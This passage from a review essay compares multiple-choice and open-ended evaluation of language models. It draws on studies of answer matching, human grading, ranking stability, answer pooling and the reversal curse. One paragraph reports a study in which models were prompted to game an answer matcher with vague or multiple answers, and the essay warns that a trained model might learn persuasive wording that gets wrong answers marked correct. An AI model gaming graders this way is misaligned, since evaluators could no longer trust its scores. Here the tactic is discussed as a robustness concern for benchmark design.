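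The 0.26 is not quite comparable with the other figures because the multiple-choice result came from a separate attempt at the problem, while the matcher and the judge graded the same replies as the symbolic checker. A model that tried the same open-ended problems twice would not succeed on exactly the same ones, so even a perfect multiple-choice test would fall short of 1. But random variation between attempts should produce errors in both directions, and these errors were heavily one-sided.

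Mathematical answers leave little room for interpretation, and so do the dates, names and figures in many news questions. In Suzgun and colleagues' news test, changing the grader never changed a chatbot's gap by more than 4 points. Descriptions of videos leave more room for interpretation. When Piercy and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4-mini grade identical video answers, the choice of judge changed a system's accuracy by up to 11.9 points. Each judge was almost perfectly consistent when it repeated the grading, so rerunning one judge would not have revealed the disagreement between them.

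On EgoSchema, the two judges gave Gemini 3.6 Flash nearly the same average rating, 58.2 and 58.0 out of 100. Yet 22.6% of its answers reached the pass mark of 80 with one judge and 30.2% with the other. Many of the answers were evidently partly right, but under a pass mark they count the same as completely wrong answers.

Piercy and colleagues' other scoring method, which matches each open-ended answer to the closest option, gives credit for some of these partial answers. The table shows how much this method changes Gemini's gap when Claude Sonnet 4.5 is the judge.

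| Benchmark | With options (%) | Open-ended, judged (%) | Open-ended, matched to an option (%) | Gap when judged (points) | Gap when matched (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EgoSchema | 80.6 | 22.6 | 73.9 | 58.0 | 6.7 |
| NExT-QA | 86.7 | 63.2 | 77.1 | 23.5 | 9.6 |
| Video-MME v2 | 68.2 | 43.6 | 49.3 | 24.6 | 18.9 |
| LVBench | 84.1 | 63.8 | 67.7 | 20.3 | 16.4 |
| Perception Test | 82.6 | 65.6 | 69.8 | 17.0 | 12.8 |
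| QBench-Video | 74.7 | 64.2 | 66.2 | 10.5 | 8.5 |

Matching cuts the average gap by about half, from 26 points to 12. It removes nearly all of the gap on EgoSchema, where random guessing among five options would account for about 5 of the remaining 7 points, so the sceptics are right about that benchmark. Most of the gap remains on LVBench and Video-MME v2, even though matching is generous and can give full marks to a vague answer that is closer to the correct option than to the distractors.

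### A test with human graders

Chandak and colleagues offer the most careful reply to the sceptics, having checked both the questions and the grading by hand. For MMLU-Pro, they divided the 800 questions that had passed their model filter among GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-32B, 200 to each. For GPQA Diamond, they skipped the filter and had all four models answer all 198 questions, for a total of 792 responses.

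Two people independently graded every reply against the reference answer, using web searches and calculators. They also rated each question from 1 to 5 on whether it was specific enough to answer without options and whether it had only one correct answer. On GPQA Diamond, they discussed the questions they had rated differently and revised their ratings where they could agree. The researchers kept a question only if both people gave it at least 4 on both counts. This left 493 questions from MMLU-Pro and 126 from GPQA Diamond.

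On these questions, recent language models that saw the reference answer agreed with a human grader about as well as the two human graders agreed with each other. Judges without the reference did worse. When DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's o4-mini judged without it, more than 80% of the mistakes were wrong answers marked as correct. Such mistakes would make the format gap look too small.

Even so, accuracy on the 126 GPQA Diamond questions fell by more than 20 points when the options were hidden, and the best model scored only about 60%. Adjusting for guessing leaves a gap of more than 10 points. In a separate test on MMLU-Pro, even the largest Qwen3 model tested, with 32 billion parameters, scored only about 60% without options.

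### How far to trust it

Both graders helped write the paper, and they lacked specialist knowledge of some subjects they graded. They spent about five minutes on each GPQA Diamond question, including grading four replies. GPQA's questions are meant to be hard to answer by searching the internet, so five minutes of searching will not always reveal whether a chemistry question has a second correct answer. The researchers acknowledge that some questions needed subject expertise and that individual annotations may be noisy.

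The best model missed about 50 of the 126 questions. If one of those answers was in fact correct, counting it would raise the model's open-ended accuracy by 0.8 points. It would narrow the guess-adjusted gap by only 0.6 points, because the formula had already credited a quarter of a mark for guessing. Eliminating a guess-adjusted gap of 10 points would therefore require about 17 of the missed answers to be correct, a third of the total, even though both reviewers had accepted these questions as having a single answer. A few such mistakes are likely, but 17 seems too many.

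The grading rule is a more serious concern. The researchers told matchers to accept an answer only if it contained everything in the reference, and to reject numbers that were more than 1% off. The human graders followed much the same rule, so their close agreement with the matchers shows that language models can apply the rule, but not that the rule is fair. Both would fail the student who forgot histones. However, the review probably removed many questions whose answers are long lists, since such questions are rarely specific enough to answer without the choices.

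The filtering also left far fewer law, psychology and history questions in the MMLU-Pro set, because science and mathematics questions more often have a single answer. The gap on the remaining questions may be a poor guide to the gap in law. Nobody can measure that gap by deleting the options, because so many legal stems depend on them, and rewriting the stems raises the problems that affected the Goya question.

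Chandak and colleagues did not test whether a model could gain undeserved credit from a matcher by giving vague or multiple answers. Their instructions leave some room for this because they allow a reply to include additional possible answers. *Gaming the Answer Matcher* (2026) tested such tactics on GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro by prompting GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen-2.5-7B to write at length or to offer several answers when unsure. None had meaningful success. A model trained to exploit a particular matcher might do better than one that is only prompted, but successful cheating would raise open-ended scores and narrow the gap, so it can't explain why the gap is so large.

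### What survives careful conversion

The 60% figure is from 2025, and newer models do better. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) repeated the GPQA Diamond comparison with current models. A panel of five language models graded each answer against the reference by majority vote. Ties counted as wrong, and no model graded its own answers. Across the 11 models with results in both formats, average accuracy fell from 66% on multiple-choice questions to 51% on open-ended ones, and the best score fell from 91% to 77%.

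*ORQA* (2026) reports a smaller drop on 480 new questions about professional knowledge, each with six options. Three frontier models scored about 78% to 80% with the options and 71% to 73% without them, when three judges graded the answers against a reference.

| Questions | Model | With options (%) | Open-ended (%) | Format gap (points) | Guess-adjusted gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, 126 human-checked (Chandak and colleagues) | Best of 2025 test | over 80 | 60 | over 20 | over 10 |
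| MMLU-Pro, rewritten (Liu and colleagues) | GPT-5 | 84.6 | 67.6 | 17 | 14 |
| GPQA Diamond, options stripped (*When Does Combining Language Models Help?*) | Best of 11 | 91 | 77 | 14 | 8 |
| GPQA Diamond, options stripped (*When Does Combining Language Models Help?*) | Average of 11 | 66 | 51 | 15 | 3 |
| Occupational questions (*ORQA*) | Three frontier models | 78–80 | 71–73 | about 7 | about 2 |

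The last column applies the same guessing formula as before. None of these gaps disappears, but two come close. The average for the 11 models on GPQA Diamond may understate how much the options helped them, because a model that is confidently wrong can do worse than a random guesser.

The 8 points for the best 2026 score may be too high. The researchers took the GPQA Diamond questions from their multiple-choice analysis and removed the options. If they used the full set, it included the 72 questions (36%) that Chandak and colleagues' reviewers had rejected as too vague or as having more than one answer. The best model missed 23% of the questions, so in principle all its misses could be among those 72. A vague question with one arbitrary reference answer would make every model fail, but the paper treats questions that all the models miss as evidence that open-ended problems are hard in a way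 that combining models can't fix.

The same figures suggest that the reviewers were strict. Even if the best model answered all 126 approved questions correctly, they would account for only 64 points of its 77% score. It must therefore also have given the reference answer to more than a third of the rejected questions, assuming it was asked all 198. A stem can be too vague for a reviewer to approve and still lead a knowledgeable reader to the intended answer. Chandak and colleagues have published their list of approved questions, so anyone with the 2026 models' replies could recalculate both scores on those 126 and see how much of the 8-point gap remains.

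## The case that multiple choice remains a sound measure

Defenders of multiple choice can accept that options raise scores. They argue that a benchmark's main purpose is to show which model is better, and a test that adds ten points to every score still ranks the models correctly. Scoring letters against an answer key also requires no judgment from a grader, which may justify some inflation in scores. And if the options help too much, test makers can write better ones. *Multiple-Choice Questions are Efficient and Robust LLM Evaluators* (Zhang et al., 2024) defends the format as efficient and robust.

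Chandak and colleagues criticize multiple choice, but they accept that a flawed test could in principle rank models correctly, and that multiple choice reliably measures how well models do on multiple-choice tests. They also think researchers were right not to switch to answer matching in 2023, because the models of the time were poor at it.

### When the order survives

Suppose model X scores 85% with answer options and model Y scores 80%. If both lose 15 points when the options are removed, X still leads, by 70% to 65%. But if X loses 20 points and Y loses 10, Y leads by 70% to 65%. The order reverses only if the leading model's loss exceeds the other model's by more than its original lead.

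Random guessing does not reverse the ranking of two models, except by chance. In the know-or-guess model, a model that knows 80% of the answers scores 85% with four options, and one that knows 60% scores 70%. The second has twice the format gap (10 points against 5), but it is behind in both formats. For the order to change, the options have to help the model that leads on multiple choice in some other way, for example because it is better at ruling out distractors.

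The news test supports the defenders of multiple choice. Suzgun and colleagues found the same order of six chatbots with and without options, whichever of three models graded the answers. Two unrelated rankings of six chatbots would match only once in 720 times. However, the weaker chatbots lost more points, so removing the options widened the gaps between them. The chatbots also differed widely in ability, with multiple-choice scores ranging from 69.0% to 95.6% in the main two-week test. The top three were within two points of each other. The format comparison used at most 150 questions per chatbot, which gives a score of 90% a standard error of more than two points, so the perfect agreement at the top was probably partly luck.

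Chandak and colleagues compared 17 models on the GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro questions that their reviewers had approved, and found that the models' ranking changed when the options were removed. R1-Distill Llama 70B and Gemma-3-27B fell considerably on MMLU-Pro, and WizardLM 2 and Llama 4 Scout fell on GPQA Diamond. GPT-4.1 nano, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku rose. With 126 GPQA Diamond questions, a score of 60% has a standard error of about four points, so neighbouring models could easily swap places by chance, but some of the changes were statistically significant. Using Llama 4 Scout or the much smaller Qwen3-4B as the grader instead of DeepSeek-V3 produced no significant changes in rank, so the choice of grader is an unlikely explanation.

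They suggest that the commercial models rose because their developers optimise them for conversation, whereas developers of some open-weight models pay more attention to multiple-choice benchmarks. They did not test this explanation. If it is right, the errors in the leaderboard ranking would favour developers who had prepared their models for the test.

Poor conversion can also change how models rank. When Chandak and colleagues repeated the comparison on all of MMLU-Pro, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-32B fell considerably in rank, which did not happen on the approved questions. The researchers argue that unsuitable questions only add noise when the aim is to rank models. But those questions may lower some models' scores more than others', and the full benchmark also has a different mix of subjects. Changes in rank on unfiltered questions are therefore weaker evidence against multiple choice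 than changes on the approved ones.

### Images and punctuation

The evidence against the ranking claim looks stronger for questions about images. Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable*, ranked seven open-weight models on three datasets, with and without answer options. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs ordered the same way in both rankings minus the share ordered in opposite ways. It is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

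| Dataset | Kendall's τ | Approximate share of pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| A-OKVQA (general knowledge) | 0.09 | 55% |
| HRBench-4K (high-resolution images) | 0.52 | 76% |
| V*Bench (high-resolution images) | 0.67 | 84% |

On A-OKVQA, the multiple-choice ranking was little better than chance at predicting which of two models would do better without options. But that ranking also depended on how the options were formatted. The researchers tried 48 formats for the same options, changing only the labels (such as A or a), the punctuation after each label and the separators between options. These changes moved LLaVA-OV from second-last to first on A-OKVQA and shifted its accuracy by nearly 50 points.

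Much of this instability comes from the tokenizer, the software that splits text into the units a model reads. Some tokenizers merge an opening bracket and a letter into one unit, so the question never contains the separate "A" that the model has to output. Gemma-3's tokenizer keeps the letter separate in every layout, and the model's accuracy varied least. On A-OKVQA, three other models scored 41 to 65 points higher than with the standard layout when each used the layout that had worked best for it on HRBench-4K.

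The low correlation on A-OKVQA may reflect bad formatting as much as any difference between choosing an answer and producing one. Rosenthal and colleagues also did not systematically check the language model that graded the open-ended answers, so some of the disagreement could come from grading.

Rankings were more stable when models differed widely in ability. On V*Bench, Gemma-3-27B scored about 11 points higher than Gemma-3-4B on average and beat it in all 48 layouts. Qwen2.5-VL-32B was only 3 points ahead of its 7-billion-parameter version and beat it in 41. Multiple choice can therefore usually separate a strong model from a much weaker one, but it is less reliable for comparing models of similar ability, which is what people use leaderboards for. Even a sizeable lead can disappear when the options are removed, as DeepSeek-V4-flash's lead over GPT-5.5 did on the atmospheric problems.

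Even if multiple choice ranks models correctly, the ranking shows only which model is better, not what share of the questions either can answer without seeing the options.

### Finding the chosen letter

A program can instantly mark a multiple-choice answer if it can identify the letter the model chose, but this is sometimes difficult. Models often write out their reasoning first and may then phrase the answer in an unexpected way. Molfese, Moroni and colleagues studied this problem in *Right Answer, Wrong Score* (2025), using eight models with one to eight billion parameters.

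The study compared three methods of identifying which option a model chose. The first takes whichever letter the model considers most probable before it has written anything, as Hendrycks and colleagues did for GPT-3. The second searches the reply for phrases such as "The answer is". The third uses xFinder, a language model trained to extract the chosen option. Four people also read a total of 1,000 replies to questions from MMLU-Redux, a corrected subset of MMLU, and recorded which option, if any, each reply gave. The table gives each method's agreement with the human readers as Cohen's kappa.

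| Method | No instructions on format | Step-by-step reasoning | Fixed answer format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable letter | 0.75 | not applicable | 0.94 |
| Phrase search | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| xFinder (8 billion parameters) | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Agreement between human readers | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

When the models reasoned step by step on the full MMLU-Redux, the phrase search found no answer in about 8% of replies. Average accuracy was 57.6% with the phrase search and 60.3% with xFinder, so the cruder method apparently understated the models' ability by nearly three points. Requiring a fixed format makes the answer letter easy to find but discourages reasoning, and accuracy with a fixed format was only 58.0% even when xFinder extracted the answers.

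One of their examples asks what a desert environment is like. When a model can answer freely, it describes the low rainfall and says that the most probable answer "may be C" ("arid and parched"), which is correct. The phrase search misses this answer, and the most-probable-letter method gives A. When the model has to reply with only a letter, it chooses D, "dry, damp, and lush".

Some replies contain no clear answer. A model may give reasons for C and then write "Answer: A", or write "C. bank" when "bank" is option B. The human readers marked such replies as invalid, but a program that extracts only the letter will record it as the model's answer even though the rest of the reply contradicts it.

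Larger models probably follow formatting instructions better, but they still make formatting errors. In the main news test, Suzgun and colleagues attributed 137 of the 1,497 errors to malformed replies in which the chatbot had found the right information. These were about 1% of all 12,600 answers, even with up to three retries for replies that did not follow the format. Multiple-choice scores can therefore be too low as well as too high, but the one to three points lost this way are small compared with most gaps between multiple-choice and open-ended accuracy.

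Letter grading is still very reliable when the model answers in a fixed format, but its advantage over answer matching has shrunk because recent matchers grade about as consistently as people do. Letter grading also used to be easier to reproduce, since a company could withdraw the commercial model that did the matching. Researchers can now keep a copy of an open-weight matcher and use it indefinitely.

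Multiple choice still has the advantage that a model cannot use persuasive wording to get a wrong answer marked correct, whereas a model trained against a particular matcher might learn to do so. Chandak and colleagues therefore suggest reporting multiple-choice scores alongside open-ended ones, so that readers can be suspicious of a model that does well only with a model grader. Multiple choice also works for questions with many acceptable answers, such as the law and history questions that their reviewers mostly had to discard. For these subjects, some inflation may be acceptable if the alternative is having no score.

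### Which format is cheaper?

Chandak and colleagues compared the cost of testing their 17 models on GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro by multiple choice and by answer matching. Matching with DeepSeek-V3 as the grader cost no more than multiple choice, which needs no grader, and matching with Llama 4 Scout cost less.

Every model wrote more when it could see the options. Typically it worked out an answer first and, if that answer was not listed, tried again or went through the options one by one. Generating this extra text cost more than having a matcher compare a short answer with a reference. Taking the most probable letter is cheaper than either because the model writes no reasoning, so this method is unsuitable for models that need to reason before answering.

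These figures leave out the work of preparing open-ended questions. Reviewing GPQA Diamond alone took the two reviewers roughly 33 hours in total. But this work only has to be done once, and writing good distractors takes work too, so saving resources is no longer a strong argument for multiple choice, at least where a suitable open-ended version already exists.

### Sharing options between questions

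The remaining argument for multiple choice is that better options can remove most of the score inflation. Adding more options isn't enough, because careless distractors can give the answer away, as some of those added to MMLU-Pro do. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) proposes answer pooling, which makes existing questions harder without anyone writing new options.

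One format combines the options from several questions about the same passage, image or topic into a single list. Five questions with four options each give a pool of 20, and the model must match each question to a different option. If the passage is about a voyage, "the captain" might be a distractor for a question about who hid the map and the correct answer to one about who fell overboard. A model can no longer dismiss an option merely because it seems out of place in the story.

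Pooling makes lucky guessing much harder. With N questions and M options in the pool, the chance of guessing every answer correctly is

(M − N)!/M!

When five questions share a pool of 20 options and each option can be used only once, the chance of guessing all five answers correctly is 1 in 1,860,480, compared with 1 in 1,024 for five ordinary four-option questions. For a single question, the chance falls from 1 in 4 to 1 in 20.

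Eltahir and colleagues tested 11 models on text benchmarks, with reasoning off or at its lowest level. They use the term "elimination credit" for the difference between multiple-choice and pooled accuracy, meaning the marks a model gained by ruling out a question's own distractors. The table shows five of the models on QuALITY, a test of long-passage comprehension, and on GPQA.

| Model | QuALITY, ordinary (%) | QuALITY, pooled (%) | GPQA, ordinary (%) | GPQA, pooled (%) |
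|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 95.5 | 92.3 | 88.7 | 81.2 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 91.6 | 87.3 | 64.8 | 56.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 76.6 | 56.2 | 65.5 | 50.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73.1 | 58.3 | 31.1 | 29.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.4 | 46.7 | 31.6 | 23.4 |

The strongest model lost only 3 points on QuALITY, while Qwen2.5-7B lost 24. Part of Qwen's loss comes from worse odds when guessing. Applying the know-or-guess formula to both of its scores reduces the difference from 24 points to about 17. Pooling also changed the order of some models with close scores. On GPQA, gpt-oss-120b fell from just above Gemini 3.6 Flash to nearly 6 points below it.

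A pooled question is longer and more complicated, which could itself lower scores. To check this, the researchers kept the pool the same size but replaced every distractor with the correct answer to a question from another group. Five models that averaged 75.8% on ordinary QuALITY questions and 59.6% on pooled ones averaged 84.2% on this version. Length and complexity therefore do not explain the drop, which occurs when the pool contains plausible wrong answers.

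Pooling can create a second correct answer if an option from one question also fits another. At least two of three screening models flagged this problem in 113 of 1,500 QuALITY questions, or 7.5%. This is much lower than the 38% of model-filtered MMLU-Pro questions that human reviewers rejected for open-ended use. However, models checked the QuALITY questions and may have missed some cases.

The method does not remove all the help that options give. On QuALITY, models chose one of the question's own four options 82% to 97% of the time, compared with the 20% expected by chance. They could evidently match options to questions and then rule out distractors among those four as before, so the elimination credit probably understates how much the options help.

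The researchers also deleted the correct answers to two of every five questions and told the models they could reply "none". Gemini 3.8 Flash still chose one of the remaining options for 17% of the questions with no correct answer. Seven of the eight open-weight models did so for at least 87%. Ordinary multiple-choice tests don't penalize this habit, because every question has a correct option.

### One hundred options

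Another approach is to add so many options that guessing and elimination become almost useless. In *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options*, Lee and Son (2026) asked five models to find the one sentence with a spelling or spacing mistake in a list of Korean sentences. They used 30 incorrect sentences and lists of 4, 10, 20, 50 and 100 sentences. For each incorrect sentence and list length, they ran 1,000 trials, each with a fresh sample of correct sentences in random order. The easy version used relatively simple correct sentences, and the full version also included complex ones.

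| Model | Easy, 4 options (%) | Easy, 100 options (%) | Full, 4 options (%) | Full, 100 options (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100.0 | 99.0 | 98.8 | 85.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.5 | 98.1 | 97.3 | 71.7 |
| A.X-4.0 | 97.7 | 95.1 | 89.0 | 56.6 |
| HyperCLOVA X Think | 98.9 | 80.0 | 92.6 | 21.2 |
| EXAONE 4.0 | 99.8 | 71.4 | 81.2 | 14.0 |

The longer lists of options separated models that had looked almost equal. In the easy version, all five models scored between 97% and 100% with four options, and EXAONE 4.0 ranked second. With 100 options, EXAONE 4.0 ranked last, nearly 28 points behind Gemini 3 Pro.

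Such drops could occur because a longer list gives a model more chances to make a mistake. Lee and Son instead see them as evidence that scores with few options overstate competence. Suppose that Gemini 3 Pro judges each sentence separately and marks one correct sentence in about 700 as wrong. A list of 100 contains 96 more correct sentences than a list of four, so its accuracy in the full version would fall from 98.8% to about 86%, close to the observed 85.7%. On this account, the model is equally good at spelling in both tests, and its score with four options was not inflated.

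A tendency to choose early options also partly explains the much larger drops for HyperCLOVA X Think and EXAONE 4.0. In the full version with 100 options, HyperCLOVA X Think chose one of the first ten sentences about 53 percentage points more often than the mistake appeared there. For EXAONE 4.0, the excess was 31 points. The models apparently did this when unsure, so it is weak evidence about their spelling. Prompt length mattered less for most models, since adding thousands of tokens of irrelevant text changed the results of the Gemini models and A.X-4.0 only modestly. The experiment covers a single task in one language, and few subjects offer 99 plausible distractors for every question.

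Both methods greatly reduce lucky guessing, and pooling also removes some of the benefit of elimination. Pooling might also help with calculation problems. A model with a wrong result can choose the nearest option, but a pool of answers to similar problems would probably contain more numbers close to its mistake. However, neither method was compared with open-ended answering, and both still show the model the correct answer. The 11 models tested by Eltahir and colleagues lost an average of 9 points on GPQA when the options were pooled, whereas the 11 models in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* lost 15 on GPQA Diamond when the options were removed. The comparison is rough because the models and questions differ, but it suggests that better options remove some of the inflation and leave a substantial part.

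## Whether recognising an answer shows the same knowledge as producing it

A model may fail to name the band that played its first gig at Manchester's Boardwalk club, yet pick Oasis from a list of four bands. A defender of multiple choice would say that the answer was stored in the model and the list helped retrieve it. On this view, part of the guess-adjusted gap is knowledge that the model has but can't use without the list, and better training might make it available in open-ended answers. An advocate of the inflation view would say that the model had only enough information to reject the other three bands, and that knowledge of the answer itself was missing.

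### Picking, checking and finding

Chandak and colleagues compare the difficulty of discrimination, verification and generation by imagining an oracle for each task, a solver that never makes a mistake. If an oracle for one task can also do another, the first task is at least as hard as the second. For example, a question might ask which two prime numbers multiply to give 2,021, with the options 41 × 47, 43 × 47, 41 × 53 and 43 × 53. The answer is 43 × 47.

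A verifier can always solve the multiple-choice version by multiplying out each pair and picking the one that makes 2,021. But being able to pick the right option doesn't mean being able to verify an answer, because discrimination relies on a guarantee that one of the options is correct. Someone who checks only final digits will see that the four products end in 7, 1, 3 and 9, and will correctly pick 43 × 47, the only one ending in 1. If she used the same method to judge 37 × 53 on its own, she would wrongly accept it, since it makes 1,961.

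When a question has only one correct answer, generation is at least as hard as verification. Anyone who can factor 2,021 can check a proposed pair of factors by finding the answer and comparing the two. This also requires answer matching, which here means recognising that 43 × 47 and 47 × 43 are the same answer. Someone who can only check answers has to try candidates one by one. That takes at most 14 attempts here, because there are only 14 primes up to 43, but the number of candidates can grow exponentially with the length of the answer. Chandak and colleagues conclude that generation is strictly harder in such cases if P ≠ NP, the unproven but widely believed conjecture that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but not quick to find.

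Generation gets easier when there are many correct answers, because a random attempt is more likely to succeed. If A of the S possible responses are correct, a solver who guesses at random and checks each guess needs S/A attempts on average, which is two if the task is to name an odd number. Generation can even be easier than verification. Anyone can draw two networks of dots and lines that cannot be rearranged into each other, by giving one three lines and the other four. But it can be very hard to tell whether two large networks with equal numbers of lines are rearrangements of each other.

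Most benchmark questions that remain after careful conversion have a single correct answer. If the argument is right, generating an answer should be hardest for these questions, and telling a correct answer from a wrong one should be easiest.

### Judging one option at a time

To test this, Chandak and colleagues ran Qwen3 models of several sizes on MMLU-Pro. For the hardest MATH problems, they used the older Qwen2.5 models because Qwen3 solves those problems too easily. For verification, they showed a model each option separately and asked whether it was correct. The model passed only if it accepted the correct option and rejected all the others.

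Multiple-choice accuracy was far higher than the generation and verification scores, which were close together, though the smaller models did somewhat worse at verification. On multiple choice alone, models with 7 or 8 billion parameters seemed to have nearly mastered both benchmarks. The gap supports the inflation view, because much of the models' apparent ability disappeared once they could no longer compare the options.

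However, this scoring rule is as strict as the one for Liu and colleagues' true-or-false questions. A model that judged each of ten options correctly 95% of the time, independently of the others, would pass only about 60% of the questions (0.95¹⁰). A model can therefore judge individual answers well and still get a low verification score, and the closeness of the verification and generation scores may be partly a coincidence.

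A model can also score similarly on both tasks while succeeding on different problems. On MATH, Qwen2.5-7B scored about 50% on verification and 52% on generation, but the Scott's π between the two sets of results was only 0.43, which implies that they agreed on about 71% of the problems. On roughly 13% of the problems, the model identified the right answer but couldn't produce it, and on about 15% it produced the answer but failed to verify it. A perfect solver would never fail to verify an answer it could produce, since it could solve the problem again and compare. Random variation between attempts probably explains some of these cases, but the rest suggest that models don't always use one ability to help with another.

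In mathematics, a model can also recognise an answer without remembering it. A model that cannot solve an equation can substitute each option into it and see which one works. A correct choice then shows that the model can check a solution, but not that it knew the solution beforehand. Factual questions, such as one about a band's first gig, cannot be answered by calculation, so they are a better test of whether seeing the options brings back stored knowledge.

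### Facts that work in one direction

Language models can learn a fact in a form they can use in only one direction. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 invent facts about fictitious celebrities, such as that Uriah Hawthorne composed "Abyssal Melodies". They then fine-tuned GPT-3 on 30 wordings of each fact, with the name always before the description for 30 facts and the description always first for another 30.

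The largest GPT-3 supplied the correct name from a description 96.7% of the time when the training sentences had put the description first, but never when they had put the name first. In the second case, it did not give the correct name a higher probability than a random name from the training data. Larger models, more paraphrases and extra examples of facts stated in both orders did not help.

The pattern was similar for real people. With ten attempts at each question, GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parents it had named, it could identify the celebrity child only 33% of the time. For example, it named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name him as her son. GPT-4's training not to reveal personal information may have prevented some answers, but Llama-1 models without such training were also much better at naming the parent than the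 child.

These results could mean that the model never learned the link from description to name, or that it learned the link but could not express it. Berglund and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot directly test which is the case. Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024) came closer in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*. They fine-tuned six open-weight models of 7 to 13 billion parameters on the same kind of fictitious facts and asked about each fact with and without four answer options. The table gives the range across the six models.

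| Order in training | Question gives | Model must supply | Open-ended (%) | Four options (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name first | Name | Description | 91.5–97.4 | 65.3–74.7 |
| Name first | Description | Name | 0.3–3.9 | 64.8–78.3 |
| Description first | Name | Description | 4.9–11.1 | 24.2–28.2 |
| Description first | Description | Name | 84.6–94.2 | 22.3–31.4 |

The second row is the best evidence in this experiment for the defenders of multiple choice. The models almost never produced these names, but they picked them from a list about 65% to 78% of the time. Under the know-or-guess model, this means they recognised 53% to 71% of the names without guessing. The distractors were names of other invented people, chosen at random from the same training set, so the options alone probably did not give the answer away. The training must have left the models with a usable link between the name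 and the description.

Lin and colleagues attribute the result to the models' tendency to start from names. They asked four of the models to write down the most relevant fact before choosing an option. For the name-first facts, the sentence they recalled had a name as its subject at least 82% of the time, even when the question gave the description. Given four names, a model can recall what it learned about each person and look for a match, as a verifier does in a discrimination task. Without the list, it would have to search every name it knows.

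In the last row of the table, models trained on description-first sentences could usually name the person when asked directly, but they did no better than chance when given four options. For example, LLaMA2-13B had learned that Uriah Hawthorne composed the symphony "Abyssal Melodies", but when his name was among the options, it attributed the symphony to Xavier Pendleton and chose him. The models apparently started from each name to recall a description, but they had learned only to go from description to name. Training for 20 passes through the data instead of 3 did not help.

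In theory, the models could have answered the multiple-choice question by producing the name and then finding it in the list. They did not, so being able to produce an answer does not guarantee choosing it correctly. The format gap for such facts is negative, and a multiple-choice test would wrongly suggest that the model had learned nothing.

The effect may be smaller on ordinary benchmarks, where models typically work out an answer before looking for it among the options. Lin and colleagues studied facts that a model had just learned from a few sentences. They also found the effect in Llama-3-70B but did not test closed commercial models. They scored open-ended replies by how many words of the reference answer each contained, so those percentages are not strictly accuracies, but this cannot explain a difference between 3% and 70%.

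### Answers a model ranks first but never gives

Lin and colleagues knew which facts their models had seen. For facts from ordinary pretraining, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for signs of knowledge inside three open-weight models: Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. They define knowledge by ranking. For each question, they pair every correct candidate answer with every incorrect one, score all the candidates, and calculate

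K_q = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher)/(all pairs)

This K_q measures ranking and is not the K of the know-or-guess model. If K_q is 1, every correct candidate outranks every incorrect one.

The researchers used about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They sampled 1,000 answers per question from the model, added the correct answer if it was missing, and had a language model label each candidate as right or wrong. They scored each candidate by the probability that the model would generate it, and by the probability that the model would reply "True" when asked whether it was correct. They also trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's internal activations to estimate whether an answer is correct. The probe's training questions did not cover the test facts.

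In one question, Gemma had to identify the company that produces the Volvo B58, a bus with the same code as a BMW engine.

| Candidate | Correct? | Probability of generating it | Probability of "True" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
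| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| K_q | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Gemma would usually answer "BMW", and it never produced "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts. But the probe ranked both correct answers above all four wrong ones, so Gemma's activations contained information that did not appear in its answers.

The probe outperformed every other score for all three models and all four kinds of question. Its average K_q was 40% higher in relative terms than that of the best alternative, ranging from 14% higher for Llama to 57% for Gemma. In every case, asking the model whether an answer was true also ranked candidates better than the probability of generating them did. The gap between recognising and producing an answer therefore appears even in scores that don't use the model's internal states.

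On 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above all incorrect candidates even though the model had not generated it once in 1,000 attempts. Some of these cases could be luck. If a question had only five distinct wrong candidates, a random ranking would put the correct answer first one time in six. The chance is much lower for questions with more candidates.

A further, conceptual objection is that defining knowledge by ranking partly assumes what the defenders of multiple choice want to show. The probe gave "Volvo Buses" a score of only 0.465, so a threshold of 0.5 applied to each answer separately would have rejected all six. It found the right answer only by comparing it with the others, which is discrimination and not verification. One point in the defenders' favour is that the distractors here are the model's own likely mistakes, which should be harder to dismiss than options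 an examiner made up.

Gekhman and colleagues also used the probe to choose answers. Averaged over the three models, the usual single answer was right 21.2% of the time. Choosing the answer the probe scored highest among the 1,000 sampled answers raised this to 23.7%, and adding the correct answer whenever it was missing raised it to 32.0%. This last gain of about 8 points came mostly from questions where the model had failed to produce the correct answer. Even with the correct answer always on the list, the probe chose wrongly 68% of the time, so it failed to recognise the correct answer for most of the questions the models got wrong.

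### Stored facts in larger models

Gekhman and colleagues tested only small models because sampling and labelling so many answers is expensive. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, studied 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro, without access to their internal activations. They collected 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and wrote ten questions about each:

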